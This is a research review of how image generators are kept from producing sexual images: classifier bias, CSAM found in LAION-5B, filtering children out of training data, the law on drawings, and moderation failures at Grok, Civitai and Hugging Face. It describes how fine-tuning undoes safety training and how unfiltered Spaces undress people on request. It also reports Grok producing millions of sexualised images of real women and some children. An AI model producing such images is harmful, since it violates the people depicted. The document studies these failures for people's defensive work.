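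The change of encoder explains the missing artists better than the filter does, since most fantasy landscapes contain nothing sexual. We can't be sure that the drop in nudity came only from the filter, because Stability AI never released a version with the new images and the old encoder.

Friedrich and colleagues later ran that kind of comparison on a different model. They trained it with each of three text encoders, both on the original dataset, in which 1.2% of images were unsafe, and on a copy with all flagged images removed. One encoder, SafeCLIP, is a version of CLIP retrained to unlearn unsafe meanings. The figures below are the shares of unsafe pictures, in nine categories, from a test in which nine out of ten prompts asked for unsafe pictures.

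| Text encoder | Filtered data | Original data |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Filtering lowered the unsafe share by roughly four points with every encoder. Switching to SafeCLIP had a larger effect than filtering. Switching from T5-Gemma to ordinary CLIP lowered the share by two points, although neither encoder was designed for safety. The choice of encoder can therefore change how often a model produces unsafe pictures, and it may explain some of the difference between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0.

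Friedrich and colleagues also found that filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. On a standard score for how closely generated pictures resemble real photographs, where lower is better, the filtered model got 28.1 and the unfiltered one 27.9. Stability AI's experience may have been different because the two filters differed greatly. Friedrich and colleagues removed 1.2% of their images, while Stability AI's threshold removed enough harmless pictures to leave a visible shortage of people. The quality score also averages over many everyday scenes, so it could miss a decline in something narrower, such as the anatomy of people in swimwear.

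### Why the filter removed so many women

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested LAION's detector and two other classifiers on pictures that were supposed to be safe for work. It used 11,106 pictures from Google Conceptual Captions, a dataset collected automatically from the web, and 11,628 from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Human annotators judged that each picture showed only women or only men. The table gives the share that each classifier wrongly flagged.

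| Classifier | Web pictures, women | Web pictures, men | Everyday scenes, women | Everyday scenes, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

LAION's detector flagged women in the web pictures 28 times as often as men. It flagged one of the 11,685 pictures without people. Leu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7, much looser than Stability AI's 0.1. At 0.1, the detector would have removed at least 18.5% of these pictures of women, and probably many more.

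Women made up 36% of the web pictures and would make up 32% after filtering at a threshold of 0.7. A model trained on what was left would have fewer women to learn from, and the remaining ones would differ from those removed.

Leu and colleagues found that most of the flagged pictures showed ordinary activities, such as playing sport, eating or posing for the camera. Few men were flagged, and many of those had features that people associate with women. Differences in clothing and pose could still explain some of the gap, because the web pictures may include more revealing photographs of women than of men.

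They also covered random parts of each picture to see which parts affected the score most. For LAION's detector, it was usually the face, especially a woman's. In one picture, a woman's face affected the score most, although the man beside her was showing much more skin. The detector seems to have learned to associate women's faces with pornography. That may be accurate for its training pictures, but it makes the detector unreliable on ordinary pictures of women, such as one of a woman eating lunch.

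The detector also flagged 12.3% of people aged about 15 to 29, compared with 3.5% of those aged 30 to 64. The safety checker sometimes flagged sausages and doughnuts. Leu and colleagues didn't measure how many explicit pictures each classifier missed, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have had a perfect score, and the table doesn't show which one is best overall.

LAION's detector is still in use. NVIDIA includes it as the NSFW classifier in a toolkit for preparing training data, as documented on the page *image.classifiers.nsfw*. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes training a fast image model on LAION-Pop, a selection from LAION-5B, after removing images with an NSFW score of 0.2 or more, which left more than 90% of them.

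Even a modest overall loss can include a large share of the pictures of one group. If women appeared in 30% of a dataset, and a filter removed 10% of the dataset, all of it pictures of women, a third of the pictures of women would be gone. Developers who report how much they removed should also report which groups of people appeared in the removed images.

### Do the filters work on anime?

A classifier trained on photographs might miss sexual anime drawings. It might also flag harmless ones because large eyes, bare legs and tight clothes resemble something in its training set.

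LAION tried to prepare its image classifier, the one with the 96.45% detection rate, for drawings. Schuhmann and colleagues added safe pictures from Danbooru and WikiArt to the "drawing" class and NSFW pictures from Danbooru to the "hentai" class, but those two classes still made up only about 10% of the 682,000 training images. The error rates cover all five classes together, so the results for drawings might be much better or worse. Stability AI used a separate, CLIP-based detector.

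How a classifier's scores are combined matters as much as how it was trained. NSFW-CNN also has a "hentai" class, but Leu and colleagues counted a picture as NSFW only if its "porn" score exceeded 0.7. A drawing that scored 0.6 for hentai could score at most 0.4 for porn, so it would pass. This didn't affect their test, which used photographs of people, but a developer who copied the rule could let through a lot of sexual anime. Adding the scores, as the DiffusionDB team did, would fix this without retraining.

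Two studies tested classifiers on other kinds of art, with differing results. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) compared moderation programs on nudity in cartoons and in photographs, and found that Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation model did better on the cartoons. In one test, OpenAI's model never flagged a harmless picture but missed many explicit ones. Riccio and colleagues found that even after further training, the classifiers they tested still struggled to distinguish artistic nudes from pornography and showed gender and stylistic biases.

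Neither study gives a separate figure for anime. A useful test would run the classifiers on several thousand Danbooru drawings that none of them had trained on, and compare their scores with the ratings from the site's users. It should report results separately for pictures of women and men, and for AI-generated drawings, where the weakness *UnsafeBench* found with generated images may matter.

Developers of anime models can filter images by Danbooru's human ratings instead of using classifiers. *AnimeAdapter* (2026) describes a tool that keeps a character's appearance consistent across images. Its developers started with about 9.1 million Danbooru entries and kept about 4.5 million that were rated safe for work and showed a single character. This should remove explicit drawings more reliably than a detector built for photographs, but that depends on whether the developers counted Danbooru's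 broad "sensitive" rating as safe.

### Suppressed content can return

Some developers don't remove sexual images before training, but adjust the finished model so that it no longer draws nudity. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Backfires* that later fine-tuning can undo this adjustment, even if every new picture is harmless. The model seems to drift back towards its earlier state before it learns the new material. Someone who fine-tunes a model only to give it a cartoon style may therefore end up with one that draws nudes when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

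In the experiments by Kim, Choi and colleagues, the safety training only hid knowledge that was still in the model. This differs from the problem Mostaque invited by suggesting that users add NSFW content, since those users would be teaching the model on purpose.

Deleting images before training should be more durable, because the model has learned less sexual content that later training could bring back, but the effect isn't permanent either. Friedrich and colleagues saw unsafe output rise when they fine-tuned their cleanest model on safe, attractive pictures. It remained lower than in the models trained on unsafe images, though the gap between the cleanest and dirtiest versions shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. The model with SafeCLIP also kept much of its advantage. Developers should therefore measure sexual output again after every later stage of training, including stages unrelated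 to safety.

### What developers do now

Most developers filter sexual images in some way, but few publish the details. Friedrich and colleagues ran their test on 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The overall share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year, while the rate for nudity stayed flat. They consider this consistent with developers filtering sexual images and paying less attention to other categories, though newer models may also be better at drawing whatever a prompt describes.

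According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba collected billions of captioned images for Qwen-Image, an open model released in August 2025, and removed sexual, violent and offensive ones in the first of seven stages of preparing the data. About 55% of the dataset was nature and general subjects, 27% design and art, 13% people, and 5% artificial pictures made to teach the model to draw text.

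In a later stage, the developers looked for subjects that the model drew badly and added more pictures of them. They also retrieved portraits, cartoon characters and celebrities, and wrote new captions that described faces, expressions and clothing. This could repair some of the damage that a strict filter does to a model's pictures of people, although they don't describe it that way. They don't say how many images the NSFW filter removed or how many of the remaining images were anime.

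*HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes a similar process with a ready-made NSFW classifier. Its developers also removed unattractive pictures while trying to keep a mix of realistic, artistic and design styles. Keeping that mix matters for anime, because filtering by an attractiveness score fitted to people who prefer photographs could remove drawings that have nothing wrong with them.

Aubin and colleagues are more open about their numbers. Their three NSFW detectors removed 1.19 million images from the MONET dataset, about 1% of those checked. Finally, they manually checked 100 of the images most similar to a few known NSFW pictures and found nothing else harmful. That is reassuring about explicit photographs, but a check of 100 images is weak evidence about a dataset of more than 100 million, especially about its drawings if the known examples were photographs.

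None of these developers describes balancing sexual content within anime. The closest example is in *AniMatrix* (2026), a paper about a model that makes anime videos. About 65% of the model's training clips were digitally produced anime from after 2010, and only 8% were in older hand-painted styles. The developers changed how often they used each kind of clip in training. They also noticed that nearly all the clips in the style of Japanese film director Makoto Shinkai showed scenery, so the model might have learned that the style meant landscapes. To prevent this, they set a minimum number of clips for each combination of style and content.

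The same method could weaken a link between anime and sexualised women. Suppose 20% of the anime pictures in a dataset are sexualised, but only 2% of the photographs are. If each sexualised drawing counted one twelfth as much as other pictures in training, they would make up about 2% of the anime material by weight, and the developer wouldn't have to delete any. Results from Friedrich and colleagues suggest this might help. When they put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of one million instead of eight million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, so the proportion mattered more than the number. But they didn't test weights, and the method needs reliable labels for sexualised drawings, which current classifiers may not provide.

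Companies that run their own service can also block requests and check finished pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) says little about training data except that OpenAI uses classifiers to keep out or reduce harmful material, but it says much more about the later checks. One program reviews each request before it reaches the image model, and another examines the text, any uploaded pictures and the finished picture.

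OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. For sexual content, the main model's results were:

| Outcome | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Safe picture | 10.4% |
| Blocked | 89.1% |
| Unsafe picture shown | 0.52% |

Across all categories, 77% of prompts led to a safe picture and 21.9% were blocked. The system therefore relies on blocking far more for sexual content than for most other kinds. The figures don't show what the image model would have drawn without the checks, because "blocked" seems to include requests that never reached it.

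The previous version showed an unsafe picture for 2.07% of the sexual prompts, about four times the new model's rate, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. The percentages are consistent with a test of 193 prompts in which one unsafe picture got through for the new model and four for the old one. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for the next version, ChatGPT Images 2.6.

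Someone who downloads an open model can leave such checks out. Friedrich and colleagues argue that changes to the training are a more durable protection for those models.

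## Sexual images of minors: dataset audits, child filtering and the law on drawings

The most serious reason to control what an image generator learns is to prevent sexual images of children. Developers have to keep images of real abuse out of the training data. They also have to stop the model from combining harmless pictures of children with pornography of adults, which is much harder.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

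In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of online services, reported that LAION-5B included links to known images of child sexual abuse. The dataset is a list of web addresses and captions, so anyone who downloaded the linked images to train a model might have stored illegal files without knowing it.

Child protection organisations keep lists of known abuse images as hashes, short codes calculated from the image files. An exact hash changes if the file changes at all, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays nearly the same when someone resizes or re-saves the picture. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, checked LAION-5B against both kinds of hash, then searched for pictures similar to the matches and used classifiers to find new candidates. The researchers did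 not view the images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

404 Media reported 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that the team had examined more than 32 million entries, about half a percent of the dataset, and believed the true number was much higher. But Thiel searched for likely matches rather than drawing a random sample, so the count can't simply be scaled up to the whole dataset.

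### Withdrawal and reissue

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from journalists only a day before their release, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. It then obtained 2.2 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, 14 million from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and more from Thiel. LAION had calculated exact hashes for its own images in early 2023, as a precaution against tampering, so it could compare the lists without opening any images.

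The Canadian list matched 1,129 links, the IWF's 18 and Thiel's 1,714. Some links were on more than one list, so the total was 2,236 different links. LAION describes this figure as an upper limit and suspects that more than half of the links no longer worked.

LAION's figure is an upper limit only for images that those organisations already knew about. Their lists don't include new abuse images, and an exact hash misses a known image that someone has re-saved. Thiel supplied 3,114 hashes in one batch, but only 1,714 links matched, perhaps because some files had changed since LAION calculated its own hashes. Stanford could therefore be right that it undercounted, even if LAION's upper limit is also correct.

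LAION released two cleaned versions on 30 August 2024. Both leave out the 2,236 links, along with 399 that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children. They differ in how much other material they exclude:

- The "research" version drops entries that LAION's NSFW detector scores above 0.95 and whose text contains suspicious keywords. This removed about 65 million entries.
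- The "research-safe" version drops everything scored above 0.45, about 176 million entries or 3% of the original dataset.

Even the looser version removes about 29,000 entries for every known link. LAION justifies this by noting that nearly all the matches had NSFW scores above 0.99. It gives 0.95 as the lowest score, although it recorded 92 samples below that in its own log of the work. An ordinary NSFW filter would therefore have caught most of the known abuse images, and the threshold of 0.1 that Stability AI used for Stable Diffusion 2.0 would have caught nearly all of them.

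Cleaning a dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it. Thiel praised LAION's work but called for "tainted models" to be withdrawn, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. In the same week, the company Runway ML took down an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, but people who had downloaded it still have their copies.

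The known links made up about one in 2.6 million entries. Removing them spares victims another copy of their abuse, but it probably does little to limit what a model can draw, because a model can combine things it learned separately without having seen an example of abuse.

### Keeping children and pornography apart

Stability AI removed sexual images before it trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 because a model trained on both sexual images and images of children might combine them. In 2024 the child safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommended that developers whose data includes adult sexual content remove images of children. Many companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, have promised to follow their recommendations.

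Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure how well removing pictures of children from training data works. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, they trained models with and without those pictures. They chose to remove children because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". Their definition covers photographs, drawings and pictures that show only part of a child's body.

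They first tested more than 20 automatic detectors of children in images. On 10,000 web pictures of people, the best one found 93.9% of those that showed a child, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures that didn't. If 7% of the images in a dataset of two billion showed children, this detector would miss about 8.5 million images of children.

Testing whether the filtered models could produce abuse images would have been illegal and wrong, so Creţu and colleagues used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Glasses slightly change how a face looks, and a model can learn them from pictures of adults. A filtered model then has to combine glasses with children, which it rarely or never saw together. The team trained small models of the Stable Diffusion 1 type on two collections and asked paid participants to judge the results.

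| | Web pictures | Pictures with faces |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Child images detected | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Child images left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts needed after filtering | 12 or fewer | 9 or fewer |

About three quarters of the images removed from the first collection showed no child (calculated from the paper's estimates).

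"Attempts needed" means the number of pictures that someone must generate for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of success within n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Needing 12 attempts means that more than a fifth of them succeed, which would not stop someone determined. To raise the number to 1,000, a filter would have to cut the success rate to about 0.3%. Filtering did, however, make the raters far less confident that a picture showed a child with glasses, and the children they did see looked about 15 on average instead of seven or eight.

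Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining protection. After the team fine-tuned the filtered models on a small set of ordinary pictures of children, one needed just one more attempt than the unfiltered model and the other needed no extra attempts. The children still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models. When the team adapted models to draw a particular real child, filtering made no measurable difference.

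A better detector wouldn't solve this for open models. To simulate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The model couldn't draw the character from any description they tried. After fine-tuning on pictures of it, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 images. One cartoon animal is a narrow test, but it shows that fine-tuning can teach a model a subject entirely absent from its original training data, and that the model can combine this subject with concepts it had already learned.

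Abuse images are more complex than the experiment's portraits with glasses, so filtering might do more to hinder generating them. But commercial models are larger and train on far more pictures, so more pictures of children would remain after filtering and the models would be better at combining subjects. Creţu and colleagues conclude that the filters available today offer limited protection for models that stay on a company's servers and none for models people can download. They didn't test filtering combined with blocking requests and checking finished pictures, which companies can do on their own servers.

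Removing the sexual images instead has similar weaknesses. Friedrich and colleagues' filtered model still produced some unsafe pictures. It kept part of its advantage after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning wasn't meant to undo the filter. The study by Creţu and colleagues is the harsher and more relevant test, because people who want abuse images will try to undo the filter.

A developer could also remove both. The strictest version is to remove all images of people, as OpenAI did for one release of its early generator GLIDE. Its researchers couldn't get that model to draw people, which also made it useless for most purposes.

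### What the filtered models lost

Standard image-quality scores hardly changed after Creţu and colleagues removed images of children from the training data. But the models did worse on subjects that often appear in pictures with children. The researchers tested this by prompting each model 50 times with each of the single words "woman", "mother" and "playground".

Both filtered models drew mothers who looked older. The model trained on faces also drew women and mothers more often as paintings or other stylised pictures. It was worse at drawing playgrounds, which makes sense because a playground photograph with a visible face usually shows a child. The other model's training collection had many pictures without people, and that model drew playgrounds as well as before.

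A more selective detector, which removed fewer pictures by mistake, fixed some of these problems but caused others. For example, the model trained on the face collection no longer made mothers look older, but the model trained on web pictures became worse at generating playgrounds.

### When nobody can tell a character's age

Anime makes both halves of the proposal harder to apply. Artists often give adult characters large eyes, small noses and smooth faces, which people associate with children. A story may not state a character's age, or may say that a character who looks about ten is a 500-year-old immortal. Fans then argue about whether the character is a child, and two moderators may reach different decisions about the same picture.

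People disagree less about how to label photographs. When people labelled the 10,000 web pictures that Creţu and colleagues used, they disagreed about only 63. Those pictures included some drawings, but the paper's main detection rates combine drawings and photographs. Several of the detectors also estimate age from faces. Such programs learn from real people, so their estimates for drawn faces may be unreliable.

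Danbooru users apply its tags for sexualised minors based on a character's appearance, and a developer can exclude every picture with those tags. But the tag "1girl" covers female characters of any age. A model trained on the full collection learns that tag from both harmless and explicit pictures, and from pictures of both schoolchildren and adult women, a mixture that Thorn wants developers to avoid.

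For a training set, it is safer to judge a character's age by appearance than by the official age, because a model learns only from the picture and its caption. This rule will exclude some drawings of small or youthful adults, which is unfair to their artists but does little harm to the model. A developer could also keep only non-sexual drawings, as was done for AnimeAdapter, and avoid deciding anyone's age. Someone could still fine-tune the model on explicit drawings later.

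### The law in Britain, the United States and Japan

Many countries ban realistic AI-generated sexual images that show a real child. Creţu and colleagues point out that laws on drawings and other fictional images vary widely in what they prohibit, the terms they use and the penalties they set.

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child, even at home and even if the child is imaginary. The image has to meet three tests:

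- It is pornographic, meaning that its maker must reasonably be assumed to have produced it solely or mainly for sexual arousal.
- It shows one of the sexual subjects that the Act lists.
- It is "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character", in the words of the Act's explanatory notes.

Under the Act, a character's age depends on the impression the image gives. If the main impression is of a child, the character counts as a child, even with a few adult features or an official age of 500.

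Photographs and images that look like photographs fall under older laws with heavier penalties. Under Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) guidance, prosecutors should treat an image as a photograph if it would look like one when printed, even if a computer generated it. Tracings of photographs also fall under the older laws rather than the 2009 offence. An AI image in anime style would normally come under the 2009 Act, and a realistic one from the same model under the older laws.

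American federal law also separates drawings from realistic images. The main child pornography statute covers computer images that can't be told apart from real ones, but leaves out drawings, cartoons and paintings. Congress had passed a wider ban on images that appeared to show minors, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2002, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, because it covered material that was neither obscene nor made by abusing a child.

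A year later Congress passed a narrower law, section 1466A of Title 18 of the United States Code. It covers drawings and cartoons, even if the minor shown does not exist. In most cases the picture must be obscene, which depends partly on local standards and on whether the picture has serious artistic or other value. The section also covers possession, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that people may keep obscene material at home. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on that ruling to dismiss a possession charge over AI-generated images, but left in place the charges for producing and distributing them. The government appealed the dismissal.

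Japan's child pornography law of 1999 protects real children. Parliament added a ban on possession in 2014 but left out manga and anime, after publishers and artists objected that drawings involved no child to protect and that a ban would threaten legitimate work. In 2020 Japan's Supreme Court upheld a conviction over computer graphics based on photographs of a real girl, so an image can be illegal even if it looks drawn. The general obscenity law, article 175 of the Penal Code, restricts the distribution and sale of explicit drawings but doesn't ban private possession.

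A drawing that is legal to keep in Japan could be illegal to possess in London. Danbooru's collection includes many such drawings, so a British developer who copies all of it for training risks committing an offence unless one of the Act's defences applies. Excluding these drawings reduces that risk and limits what the model learns.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has since added an offence in England and Wales of making or adapting something for use in creating child sexual abuse images. The wording seems aimed at models and adapters made for that purpose, not at general ones that someone could misuse. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gave 29 June as the Act's expected start date, but in late August the official text still marked the section containing this offence as not yet in force.

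The Act also extends an existing ban on "paedophile manuals" to guides about prohibited images, which include drawings. It lets the government authorise organisations to possess illegal generators for purposes such as testing, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Authorised testers could directly measure what Creţu and colleagues had to estimate using glasses as a proxy.

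### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The IWF sorts AI images by the same British distinction. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that the charity found 4,586 realistic AI images of child sexual abuse in 2025, about 1% of all the abuse images it identified that year. Girls appeared in 97% of the cases. The charity separately recorded 81 AI images as prohibited, the class for cartoons and other pictures that don't look like photographs. Its *AI CSAM Report 2026* gives a larger total of 8,029 for the year because it includes videos.

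In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found 6,310 AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025, as bdnews24.com reported in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). BRF's *Immer mehr KI-Bilder von Kindesmissbrauch im Netz* gives the 2025 figure used for comparison as 4,512, which makes the increase 40%. The IWF's annual data gives 4,586 for 2025, which would make it 38%.

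The comparison probably doesn't include drawings. Its 2025 figure is slightly lower than the number of realistic images alone, so the IWF doesn't seem to have added the 81 prohibited images, and it presumably counted 2026 the same way. Even if it did include drawings, so few would hardly affect the trend.

The increase covers only what the charity's analysts found and assessed. More reports from the public or more searching would raise the number even if people made no more images. But reports to Report Remove, a British service that helps children get explicit images of themselves taken offline, also suggest an increase. By early October, the service had received more reports of faked or altered images than in all of 2025.

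The IWF's figures are a poor guide to how common sexual drawings of minors are. Danbooru's users have tagged about 2% of its pictures as such drawings, or some 200,000 images, while the IWF recorded 81. People drew most of the Danbooru images by hand, and many may not meet the British tests for a prohibited image, but the gap is still too large to treat the 81 as an estimate of how many anime-style images of this kind people make with AI.

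## Limits after training: Grok, Civitai and Hugging Face

After a model is trained, the company that runs it can still block requests, check the pictures it produces and decide who sees them. A site that hosts other people's models can decide which ones to carry. These controls matter most for sexual pictures of real people, because curating the training data does little to protect those people. When the user supplies a photograph or an adapter, a model can produce a nude of a particular woman even if its training data included no pictures of her.

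### Eleven days of Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users on X can ask Grok's account to alter a picture, and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025 Musk announced a feature for editing any picture on X with one click. Many users asked Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in ordinary photographs.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. The British non-profit took a random sample of 20,000 from some 4.6 million images and used an AI program to pick out the sexualised ones. It found 12,995. Using an AI-assisted search and a manual check, the researchers also identified 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. Each sampled image stood for about 231 on X:

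12,995 × 231 ≈ 3,000,000

101 × 231 ≈ 23,300

Chance could shift the first estimate by only about 1%. The second is based on 101 pictures, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone.

The definition affects the total far more than chance does. It covered sexual positions and situations, but also anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. A holiday photograph in a bikini would count, so the 3 million are not all nudes, or even nearly all.

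The count also left out drawings, because the program looked only for photorealistic people. A sexualised anime picture would have been counted in the other 35%, along with landscapes and jokes. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that Grok also made about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children. If that estimate came from the same sample, it was based on about 43 pictures, and cartoons made up three in ten of the images of children. There is no matching figure for drawings of adults, so we can't tell from the Grok episode how common sexualised anime was on X.

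Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) made a separate estimate for The New York Times in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of Grok's images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised, or at least 1.8 million. This estimate leaves out men and children. The model used to find sexual content also appears to have been OpenAI's moderation tool, which classified many of Civitai's R-rated pictures as safe.

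Neither estimate shows how many of the images were edits of real photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's researchers did not have the prompts or the original pictures, so they couldn't tell altered photographs from images of invented people, or judge whether anyone had consented. Edits probably made up most of the total, since the surge followed the new feature and the Times found users flooding the account with requests to alter real photos. In the nine days before the surge, Grok had posted only 311,762 images, about a fourteenth as many as during it.

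The harm is therefore different from any that a picture of an invented anime character could cause. One woman publicly told Grok to delete a sexualised image of her and said she had not given permission. Her complaint would be just as valid if the picture affected no one else who saw it.

### What X changed

On 8 or 9 January, X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, it added technical limits on undressing people in images and said it would no longer let anyone ask the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, according to Conger and colleagues.

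X could therefore prevent much of this once it decided to. But the limits applied only to Grok's account on X. On 22 January, users could still make sexual content in private on Grok's separate app and website, where no outside researcher could sample it.

X removed the images more slowly than Grok generated them. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on 15 January. Some image files stayed online even after X removed the posts containing them.

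### Models of real people

A company like xAI controls every request its model receives. Civitai controls requests to generate pictures on its site, but not requests people make to models they have downloaded. It controls downloads mainly through its rules on which models people may upload.

*Deepfakes on Demand* counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai by the end of 2024. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 downloads each. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* instead used the site's own flag for real people and found it on about 15% of all adapters, which would be roughly 33,000, close to the first count.

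Almost all of the models of real people depict women. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell) checked the names and descriptions of 15,349 models built on two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. It identified about 2,080 as models of real people, and 96% of those showed women. Among the 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 97 showed women, one showed a man and two showed mixed groups. The tag "Celebrity" is misleading, since at least one of the women had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

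The researchers couldn't tell how many downloads led to sexual pictures, because people make those on their own computers. About 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", while only 0.1% were tagged "nsfw". These shares may understate sexual use, since Civitai already banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason not to mention it. The ban covered the example pictures on a model's page but not the model itself, which users could download and run privately. Some models may also have had ordinary uses, such as parody.

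A small number of people uploaded most of the models. Of 2,804 uploaders, 1,397 had shared only one model each, and the other half had uploaded 96% of the total. One person had uploaded 975. Money was probably not the main motive, because all the celebrity models together had received tips worth about $1,500. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning the most active uploaders would help. The concentration of uploads supports this, at least on a site where banned users can't easily return.

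They also found that Civitai could enforce a rule when it tried. They came across no models for photorealistic depictions of minors, and the site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images.

### Payment companies and the ban of May 2025

Civitai changed its rules on real people under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes the first step, in April 2025, when Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. Civitai also stopped creators earning money from content that showed real people and made such content harder to find.

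This didn't satisfy the site's card processor, which cut it off in May. The same month, Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company partly attributed the decision to new AI laws in the United States and Europe. A competitor, Tensor.Art, later announced "temporary" restrictions covering celebrities and pornography, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

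Payment companies can force a site to act quickly because it needs them to process its payments. But the restrictions that result often don't separate pictures with a victim from pictures without one. Civitai's April rules applied to drawings of invented adults as well as to photorealistic images, and Tensor.Art restricted pornographic models whether or not they depicted anyone real. An artist who drew only fictional characters could lose a place to publish because of other people's deepfakes.

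### From one host to another

Civitai gave uploaders short notice before removing the models. Users organised to save them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, a much larger, general site for sharing AI models. That is about a seventh of the number *Deepfakes on Demand* had counted on Civitai. It is unclear how many of the others survive elsewhere, but the ban could not remove copies people had already downloaded.

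Hugging Face had previously hosted few models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues had checked Stable Diffusion and Flux models and identified 197 of real people there, against 1,884 on Civitai. Hugging Face prohibited sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. Its written policy on depicting people without consent was also stricter than Civitai's had been, so looser rules were not the reason the models arrived there.

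Hugging Face's weak point was enforcement. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the models were still online more than a week after 404 Media's article. A spokesperson said the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and encouraged people to report it. Hugging Face removed some of the models after Transformer sent links to those it had found, but by 24 July 2025 it had not banned the few accounts that seemed to have uploaded most of the collection.

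Civitai's ban may still have helped. Many casual users won't look for a model on another site, and fewer people see a file in an archive than on a popular gallery's front page. A count of downloads before and after the move would show how much use fell, but nobody has published one.

### What AI Forensics tested on Hugging Face

Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", small web pages on which visitors can try a model without installing anything. There were about 1.5 million by July 2026, on every subject. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, studied them for AI Forensics, a European non-profit, in three ways:

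- They collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model read the code of those that produced pictures or video. Only 3% checked the result before showing it, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture.
- They tried the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces on an AI-generated picture of a person. Seven of the top nine undressed her when asked plainly.
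- They set up image-editing Spaces of their own, which recorded requests for a week but returned only an error message.

The first test covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter from Senator Margaret Hassan published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. The 3% is therefore about 15 Spaces. Some others may send requests to an outside company with its own filter, which wouldn't appear in a Space's code. The second test suggests that such hidden filters were uncommon among the leading editing tools, although nine is a small number.

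The third test gives a rare view of requests that nobody chose to publish. It covered 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. An AI model sorted them, and the researchers checked a subset.

| Requests | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 790 |
| To undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Involving a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

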